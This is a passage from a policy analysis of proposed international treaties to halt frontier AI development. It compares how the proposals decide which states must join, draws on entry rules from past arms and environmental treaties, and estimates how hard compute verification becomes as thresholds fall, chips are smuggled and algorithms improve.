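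Russia nevertheless has a strong interest in a halt, because an American or Chinese superintelligence might neutralise its nuclear deterrent and it has little prospect of building superintelligence first. A halt would give Russia much of the same protection even if it didn't sign, so members would need to offer something that outsiders don't receive. They could offer a role in inspections, since a government that fears a surprise attack has good reason to want its own inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. In return, Russia would have to admit inspectors to its own data centres. Relief from existing sanctions might be worth more to Moscow, but Western governments would be reluctant to trade it for a promise about AI while the dispute over Ukraine continued.

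## How proposed agreements decide who must join

India, Russia and the UAE could each ask for more if an agreement could not start without them. The main proposals have very different rules on which states must join. Scher and colleagues and Plan A both start with the United States and China, but differ on who should follow. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The researchers who described the "Vassal's Wager" have drafted a treaty that middle powers could start without the United States or China.

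| Proposal | What starts it | Who should eventually belong | How members settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A deal between the United States and China | Nearly all states | A council of the two, which can add members; each has a veto |
| Plan A | A deal between the United States and China | States with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | Bargaining between governments |
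| Belfield | Cooperation among allied governments | Any state that wants to import advanced chips | An international agency certifies each state's regulation |
| Middle-power treaty | Members with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | All states, including both leaders | Members agree in advance which penalty follows which breach |

### Two governments in charge

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council sets the budget, appoints the head of a technical body and approves challenge inspections, which one party demands of another. Every new policy needs consensus. The council can invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

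Ordinary members would give up a lot of control. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore these, and the council's own amendments would bind every member as soon as the council agreed on them. A South Korean company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. In return, the council's members would fund the regular budget.

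Many governments would object to being supervised by the two countries with the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and that its membership is open to negotiation, since powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests. But each new member adds another veto. If each member independently supported 90% of proposed changes, a council of two would adopt 81% of them and a council of ten only 35%.

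Deadlock would be a particular problem for a limit on compute, because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. The head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A single council member could therefore keep the old limit in place while better algorithms made it more permissive.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its own right, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories.

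According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies while everyone else could check what they were doing. The plan has no council with defined powers. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice everywhere once a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other before agreeing to a ban.

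*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal. Under the plan, each leader could destroy much of the other's computing power but would lose its own in doing so, and the essay argues that neither would accept that risk without first having rules for settling disputes. It argues that probably no such rule would suit both, and that either leader is unlikely to let third countries cast the deciding vote. One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that handling disputes case by case, with all research in the open, would still be better than what exists now, and that they would adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. That may satisfy the two leaders, but a smaller state would not know whether joining gave it any say.

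Plan A accepts looser arrangements partly on the expectation that no treaty will last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU as peripheral, although all of them have leverage and would bargain. Plan A's target of declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years supports his objection. About 82% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, and what American companies hold abroad brings the total to perhaps 90%. The rest belongs to other countries' companies and governments, so the United States and China could start Plan A alone but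 could not complete it without other countries.

### Chips as the price of admission

Belfield would begin with allies, whereas Scher and colleagues would begin with the adversary. Belfield's international agency would grow out of a network of public AI safety institutes formed by the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea and other friendly governments, without China. The agency would check whether each state properly regulated frontier training, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar chip exports to states that failed the check. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in one joint project, which would have five phases and end with agreements with adversaries.

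A rule of this kind avoids arguments about which states to name or how many seats to create. Every state faces the same test, and any state that wants chips has a reason to pass it. Belfield notes that each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An earlier version of the MIRI draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a similar rule. Its Article VI, "AI Chip Production Monitoring", permits sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to parties but not to outsiders.

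The rule puts little pressure on a state that makes its own chips or already has enough. China could fail the test and still equip a 10²⁶ FLOP training run with Huawei's chips. The scheme would therefore work better for supervising frontier AI as it advances than for halting it. Belfield presents it as something to build over years or decades, starting with cooperation among allies. He also says the case for it would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on very large amounts of compute.

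Exporters may also make exceptions for a valuable customer. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control exports of nuclear equipment, exempted India from its usual conditions after American lobbying, although India had never signed the NPT. Washington's approval of H200 sales to China suggests that a ban on chip exports would face the same pressure.

### The 20% rule and India

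The middle-power treaty would restrict members' AI trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research with penalties that rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. These measures would take effect only once members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Countries that signed early could therefore show they were willing to act, without having to confront the United States or China alone.

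Six wealthy allies of the United States are the obvious first candidates. The shares below are calculated from International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations estimates of population, both for 2025.

| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| UK | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
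| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Australia | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| **All six** | **30%** | **9%** |
| **All six and India** | **34%** | **27%** |

The six pass the GDP test easily, and would still pass if GDP were adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which would reduce their share to about 23%. But they are nearly 900 million people short of the population threshold.

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could fill that gap alone. Without India, the United States or China, the six would need at least four more countries. Adding Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would bring them to just under 19% of the world's population, and adding Brazil would take them past 20%. India therefore has no formal veto, but replacing it would mean negotiating separately with four governments that have little else in common.

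The EU and India could start the treaty by themselves, with about 21.5% of world GDP and 23% of the population. They have large markets, but their only major point of control over the chip supply would be ASML's lithography machines. Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory makers would be outside the treaty. Requiring at least two or three of the main chip-supplying states to join would fix this, but would give those states more bargaining power.

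The G20 includes most of the governments involved. Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026) puts the group at around 85% of world GDP and about two-thirds of the world's population. Without the United States and China, the other members account for roughly 42% of GDP and 45% of population, about twice what the treaty needs. But the G20 would be an awkward place to negotiate the treaty, because the United States set the 2026 agenda and made limiting regulation one of its priorities.

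### What entry rules did to earlier treaties

A treaty usually states which ratifications it needs to enter into force. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and had helped negotiate it. India opposed this rule and refused to sign. Almost 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 are missing. These include the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

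If a treaty can enter into force only after every state it names has ratified it, none of them can be absent, but each has a veto. An AI treaty that named every country with a large data centre would probably be blocked, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been. The test ban has still had some effect. Its monitoring stations operate, and between 1999 and 2023 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

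The NPT needed ratification by three named states, the United States, the UK and the Soviet Union, and by any 40 others. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons but joined only in 1992. The treaty could do without them for 22 years because it was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. A halt to frontier AI could not leave out a country already at the frontier for nearly as long.

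Scher and colleagues could adapt this rule by naming the United States and China and adding a number of other states. Their draft gives parties 120 days after entry into force to declare and consolidate their chip clusters, but its closing articles set no condition for entry into force.

Other treaties take effect only once countries responsible for a set share of the problem have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify. That left 64% among the others, but only 47% without Russia, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia joined. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol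 took effect in February 2005.

India could be in a similar position under the 20% rule. It might ask for trade terms or technology unrelated to AI safety, and the other members would have to decide whether to grant these requests or approach four more countries instead.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was much easier to start. It required 11 ratifications from states that together made up at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The large consumers wanted the treaty, so it took effect on schedule in January 1989. Nearly every state later joined, helped by limits on trade with non-members and a fund for poorer members.

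The best precedent for starting an agreement without the leading states is the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty for AI, already borrows principles from it. The convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown, although neither Russia nor the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, had ratified. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. By staying out, it would have lost influence over the new inspection body and exposed its chemical industry to trade restrictions. Russia ratified in November 1997.

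The convention's deadline hurried governments that already largely accepted the goal. The United States had helped write the convention and had already agreed with Moscow to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Middle powers could hope to set a similar deadline for Washington and Beijing, but it is harder to change the mind of a government that wants to win a race than to hurry one that agrees with the goal.

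### Counting compute

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal rule but count shares of the world's compute. A two-thirds threshold would be too low, because the United States, with about 72%, would meet it alone. The threshold would have to be above 90% to make China's 10% necessary. At 91%, the United States and China would be the only countries able to block the treaty alone, though several others could still block it together.

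A 91% threshold would still leave up to 9% of the world's compute outside the agreement, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI had then. Damage to the ozone layer is roughly proportional to total emissions, so a treaty covering most consumption prevents most of the damage. With AI, one organisation with a small share of the world's compute can be enough to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. To make a 10²⁶ FLOP training run take two years, the parties would have to limit an outsider to about 3,200 H100s, or 0.016% of the world total, and no realistic condition for entry into force could be that strict.

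The date of the count also matters. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols used figures from past years, so a government could not increase its weight in the count by polluting more. If the world's stock of AI compute grew as fast as chip sales have, a count two years old would miss more than four-fifths of the current stock, but an up-to-date count would reward governments for buying chips before the negotiations.

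A better rule might bring the treaty into force once the United States and China ratify it, then give the parties a deadline for limiting how many chips any non-member could put under one organisation's control. The treaty would have to reach many more states to meet that deadline.

### Self-enforcing treaties and the weakest participant

There is no world government to make states keep a treaty. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett analysed self-enforcing environmental agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

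A simple version of his theory has 20 identical states. A state that restrains itself gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. Two members would each lose by cooperating, but three would each gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and it would lose its 0.5. A fourth member would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, but if it left, it would get 3 from the other three's restraint without restraining itself. The agreement therefore settles at three members, even though each state would gain 17.5 if all 20 joined.

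If each state gives up 17.5 by restraining itself, the agreement settles at 18 members. That is nearly every state, but even full cooperation would give each only 2.5. This illustrates Barrett's discouraging result that voluntary treaties tend to attract more members when states have less to gain from cooperating.

A high entry threshold is less useful than it looks. If the treaty took effect only with all 20 states, none could stay out and benefit from the others. But if one refused at the last moment, the remaining 19 would each gain 16.5 by going ahead without it. They would therefore be tempted to change the rule, and the holdout can foresee this.

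Barrett also classifies global goods by whose effort determines the result. Limiting climate change depends mostly on the total effort of all states, while eradicating a disease depends on the state that does least, because smallpox could have spread again from the last infected country. A state gains little by neglecting vaccination when every other state has finished, since its own people would suffer. Such efforts mainly need assurance that others will do their part, and money for states that cannot afford theirs.

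A halt to frontier AI also depends on the weakest participant among the states that could reach the frontier. A state with neither chips nor researchers can stay out without harm until it acquires one or the other. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed that superintelligence would do so, a halt would resemble the eradication of smallpox. No government would want to be the exception, and the agreement would mostly have to fund monitoring and reassure its members.

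A government that expects to control superintelligence has the opposite incentive. The more its rivals hold back, the better its chance of winning, so a halt makes cheating or staying out more attractive. A single exception can still ruin the agreement, and such a government wants to be that exception, which makes the problem much harder than eradicating a disease.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) expects governments to disagree in this way. It finds it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate and some powerful actors want the wealth and power it seems to promise. MIRI argues that the threat of punishment will not deter those actors, so the others must prevent them from succeeding. It therefore compares a halt more to a wartime alliance than to the NPT. Chinese Nationalists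 and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union. Those allies cooperated without much trust, but they could all see the enemy. MIRI concedes that people might not regard superintelligence as a clear or external threat.

Each member of an agreement would prefer that others pay for inspections and bear the cost of sanctions, but a few large states can supply enough enforcement if they gain enough from it themselves. In Barrett's terms, the United States and China could be a self-enforcing group of two. A halt would then need very wide compliance, but only a few states would have to pay for enforcement, which fits Scher and colleagues' budget rule.

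Trade restrictions can also change whether a state gains by joining. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol's trade limits made staying out costlier as more states joined. The middle-power treaty relies on the same effect, but its threshold is low for this purpose. When members have 20% of world GDP, each gives up AI trade with the other 80%, while an outsider loses access to only 20%. If AI trade were proportional to GDP and nothing else mattered, a state would gain by joining only after the members had more than half of world GDP.

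All countries except the United States and China together have about 57% of world GDP, so they could pass that point in principle. In practice, the best models and chips come from American companies, and losing access to them would hurt members far more than the GDP figures suggest. Trade incentives would therefore work against the treaty's first members, who would have to join because they feared superintelligence.

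### Pressure on one member at a time

Critics of the middle-power treaty expect the United States to draw its members away one by one. The United States could offer Japan better access to models, threaten Canada with tariffs and remind South Korea that it relies on US military protection. The draft letter to 35 Pax Silica partners suggests that some officials would be willing to try. Members might find China no more reliable as a supplier of models. The Jerusalem Post reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading ones.

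The drafters reply that members would retaliate together under rules fixed in advance, so a superpower could not single out one of them as the instigator. They would also consider very heavy penalties for leaving. Penalties might hold the group together once it existed, but they would make it harder to form, because a government unsure about the treaty would be less willing to join if it could not easily leave. The drafters accept that penalties cannot replace conviction. They think a bribe would have little effect on leaders who believed that, even in the best case, superintelligence would leave their country under another's control.

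Timing is a harder problem. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get it first. The treaty therefore recognises a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research. Economic pressure is meant to at least slow both countries while middle powers prepare a military deterrent. But a threat by middle powers to attack American or Chinese data centres would be hard to believe, and could frighten away India and other countries whose membership the treaty needs.

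Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the search for leverage over the two leaders unrealistic. He would have safety advocates in middle powers work on making the use of AI go well at home. He is probably right that middle powers could not force both leaders to halt in the next few years, but they might still be able to have a treaty ready before either leader wanted to join. The first 65 states to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention fixed the date it would take effect while the United States was still undecided.

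## How verification changes as more states have AI compute

Every state that joins an agreement adds data centres to inspect, and usually wants to know what inspectors find in other states. The difficulty of verification depends mostly on the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to find. They could check factory-sized data centres by visiting a limited number of countries, but they would need access almost everywhere to find a single rack in an office.

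### From a declaration to an inspection

Governments would begin by declaring their data centres and the chips in them, and other members would compare each declaration with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's claim that about 99% of relevant compute sits in data centres large enough to declare. That is plausible for chips in use, but Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, and a list of working data centres would not have included it.

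Inspectors would then track chips from the factory to the site, recording them as they left, counting them again on arrival and installing cameras to show that none went missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres because only a few factories make the chips, secret data centres can be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several small sites.

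Chips could also report their own location. Servers in several known places would each send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes controls on moving chips and changes to their design as promising, because frontier developers need the hardware.

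Counting chips can reveal large discrepancies even without new technology. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

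Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs every job and inspectors re-run a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. If the log accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a banned training run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. In one design, groups of 128 chips have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers, but not the constant stream of updates that groups must exchange to train a large model together.

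Most of these tools still need development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a serious effort could make data centres verifiable within a few years, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring devices for its plan would take one to two years. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until the technology is ready.

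Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no help from the suspected state, such as satellite surveillance, from those that need its permission. Satellites work well for a campus like Horinger, where researchers could count the cooling units, but they would not detect 16 chips in an office. To find those, intelligence agencies would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, sales records and short-notice inspections.

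### How the threshold determines which states need inspecting

The time a cluster needs to reach a training threshold is

training time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

If a training run achieves 40% of an H100's rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues' ban begins, in about three days. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval. Inspectors would therefore probably miss many small runs that legally required approval.

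The table shows how many chips are enough to reach each threshold within a year. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025 of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Threshold, FLOP | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Who has that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | $31,000 | Almost any university or technology company |
| 10²⁴ | 79 | $2.5 million | Small public clusters, probably including the University of Cape Town's |
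| 10²⁵ | 790 | $25 million | SK Telecom, which trained A.X K1 |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | $250 million | Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, the Abu Dhabi government's cloud |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | $2.5 billion | The largest campuses, mostly in the United States |

With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would need regular access to only a few countries. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana. It found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspections would have to cover all three, along with most countries that have a research university.

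A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is also far below the frontier. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 940 times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but a limit this low greatly increases the number of governments that need to cooperate.

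A lower threshold also requires stricter accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 0.8% of a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.2% of the site's annual chip-hours to show that no such run took place. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to account for a little over a fifth.

Small sites could also work together. One hundred unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $50 million in total, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks if the distance between them didn't reduce their efficiency. If slow connections wasted 70% of their capacity, they would need two months. Inspectors would therefore have to notice when one buyer, directly or through intermediaries, collected many small lots of chips.

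### What an untracked 1% could do

One per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents. An organisation that controlled that much could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and 10²⁶ in about two weeks. It could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in four and a half months, not counting the experiments beforehand.

In practice, a missing 1% would be scattered among many owners, so a better test is how much one government could hide. *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If each country hid the other 1.5% of the compute on its territory, China would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 216,000. China could then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months, and the United States in about two weeks. China would therefore have good reason to ask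 for a limit on the number of missing chips instead of a percentage.

Hiding the same percentage of compute matters less in a smaller state. A country that hid 1.5% of its 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the hidden chips. Twenty such countries would together have as much hidden compute as China in this example, but they would have to pool it without anyone noticing.

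The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. Plan A lets supervised laboratories keep advancing in the meantime, so the secret project would have to catch up with their progress too. If everyone else stopped advancing under a halt, China's 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in about two and a half years, or sooner with better algorithms. A halt therefore needs a more complete count of chips than Plan A does.

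### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls are the closest thing so far to a large test of chip tracking, and many chips have got past them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports alone cover nearly 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China.

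The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It also made a separate estimate, based on the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the amount each sells, with a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, had earlier estimated 452,000. The broad agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on earlier work by CNAS.

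This uncertainty would weaken the first declaration. American officials could check China's legal purchases against Nvidia's records, but they have no such records for smuggled chips. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100-equivalents and China declared 660,000 of them, the declaration would match the best outside estimate and leave 940,000 hidden. The hidden chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three days. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so Chinese owners may have little to fear from their government if they declare them. A promise not to confiscate declared chips would also encourage owners to come forward.

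The export controls may also be too pessimistic a guide to how an agreement would work, because only the American government wanted them to succeed. Under an agreement that both governments supported, Chinese police could raid smugglers whom American officials cannot reach. New chips would also be easier to track, and if sales kept growing at the rate Epoch AI reports, they would soon outnumber the old ones. But if the agreement froze the frontier, the old, uncounted chips would remain just as useful for reaching it.

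### States that pass chips on or rent them out

According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much computing power per dollar as the hardware in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that only pass through a port, so the discrepancy is a lead for investigators, not proof of smuggling.

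Shipping documents that name the chips reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian discrepancy. An inspectorate would need both countries' customs records and the power to open crates.

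If a transit state lets chips through, an outsider can equip a laboratory even if every chipmaker obeys the rules. The United States has already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules.

Customs checks don't stop developers from using chips they rent abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). No chip had to cross a border, so only someone who could check the jobs inside those data centres would have known what the engineers were training. Malaysia said it was looking into the report.

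The same problem will grow with the Gulf's data centres. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says the deal announced in 2025 would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Even if each chip were no better than an H100, G42's share for one year could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. Inspectors would need the American companies to identify their customers and the UAE to let them in, so an agreement that left out the UAE would lack this access even if it covered every laboratory.

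### Two inspecting governments or an international inspectorate

Two governments that inspect each other need two inspection teams. If every member of a larger agreement inspected every other, ten members would need 90 teams and fifty would need 2,450. A shared inspectorate would need about one team per member, so an agreement with more than a handful of members would almost certainly set one up.

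Monitoring hardware would be a fairly small expense at large sites. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE, that would be $30 million to $300 million.

Inspectors would cost proportionately more at small sites. Suppose that monitoring a site day and night takes five inspectors and costs $1 million a year. That is negligible for a $30 billion campus, but each year it would equal 40% of the price of a 79-chip cluster. Scher and colleagues would reduce the cost by moving scattered chips into fewer monitored facilities. For a small country, this could mean keeping its chips in a neighbour's data centre, although many governments started national AI programmes to avoid such dependence.

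Secrets get harder to protect as more countries send inspectors. In a two-party agreement, a dishonest inspector can pass a laboratory's methods to one rival government, but an international team could leak them to many, including some that would otherwise be years behind. The worry has a precedent, since American intelligence agents worked undercover among the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

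A trusted data centre could limit what inspectors learn by re-running a job and revealing only whether the result matched the log, but every member would have to trust the centre's chips and software. Two governments might achieve this by building the centre together. It would be harder with twenty, most of which would lack the experts to check the centre themselves. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes build up technical capacity for verification together, which would give smaller members a source of expertise other than the United States or China.

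Plan A reduces the problem of industrial secrets by requiring laboratories to publish their research, but its monitoring could still expose the public's conversations with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that inspectors' taps would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems, while a firm promise not to store users' data would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute were private. People in smaller countries may also worry that the governments reading their data might be foreign.

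International bodies can also be slow to act on what they find. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and did not report the case to the UN Security Council until February 2006. In Gan's model of a pause, the time to respond to a secret programme starts at 12 months and then shrinks. A government with its own inspectors could act on their evidence within days, though it would also be freer to act on a mistake.

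Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches, proposing a shared technical body and special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance independently. This makes sense because the two countries contain most of the world's compute and neither would rely entirely on an international agency to watch the other. The shared body could inspect the many smaller sites. Other members would be exposed if the United States and China agreed to overlook each other's violations, since few of them have the satellites or intelligence agencies to detect such violations themselves.

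### Putting data centres in other countries

Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side's data centres are within its rival's reach. This needs willing host countries, which would receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the chips before they were captured. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government to keep working.

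Canada and Mongolia would then become essential to the agreement without building a frontier model. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so every American chip sent there would have to pass through or over one of them. Its annual economic output is roughly $25 billion, less than the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase. The payments could transform the country, and Mongolia would have little power to refuse either of its much larger customers.

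Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the threat would work quickly enough. Under Plan A the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A cheat with that much hardware might improve its AI so fast that inspectors would be too late if they needed a few days to detect the violation. The cheat could also copy its models elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres.

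A third capable party makes the arrangement much harder. Suppose Europe reaches the frontier and puts some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop a European violation alone, because it would need China to destroy the others. Forethought points out that China and Europe might instead cheat together. Plan A projects that countries other than the United States and China will have 45% of the world's compute by 2040, so this situation would be normal.

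Requiring "continue" messages from every major party would solve part of this problem, since any one of them could then stop the others' chips. But each new party would be another government that could shut down everyone's data centres by mistake or as blackmail.

Forethought leans towards freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting AI advance slowly through better software. Inspectors would then have a fixed stock of hardware to track, and fewer countries would acquire enough of it to be dangerous. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

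### How better algorithms add states to the list

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, smaller clusters will become capable of training today's models. A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would require the following hardware for a one-year training run:

| Years from now | H100s needed | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | $250 million |
| 2 | 880 | $27 million |
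| 4 | 98 | $3 million |
| 6 | 11 | $340,000 |

The list of states to inspect would therefore grow even if nobody bought another chip. Today it would include countries with a large supercomputer or a big cloud company. In four years it would include countries with a cluster like Cape Town's. In six years the run would fit within the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored, which equals about four of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026.

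*Introducing Plan A* gives a longer timeline. It predicts that agreements that don't depend on trust will become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on academic hardware, but says this leaves time to act "before a few decades are up". The timelines may differ because the sources define dangerous AI differently. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train today, then at the same rate of improvement, it would be about 12 years before 16 H100s could train one in a year.

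Restrictions on algorithmic research could gain more time than any improvement in inspections. If they slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 15 years, instead of fewer than six, before 16 H100s could do what takes a 10²⁶ FLOP run today. But research is harder to inspect than chips because a few people can do some of it with a whiteboard and a small computer, and every additional country with trained researchers is another place where this can happen.

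## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to inspections of this kind. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments promised to hold regular talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials say the two leaders also reached an understanding on military decisions. None of this limits the AI either country can build.

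### The September commitments

The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The Biden administration had tried similar talks but appears to have held only one round, in Geneva in May 2024.

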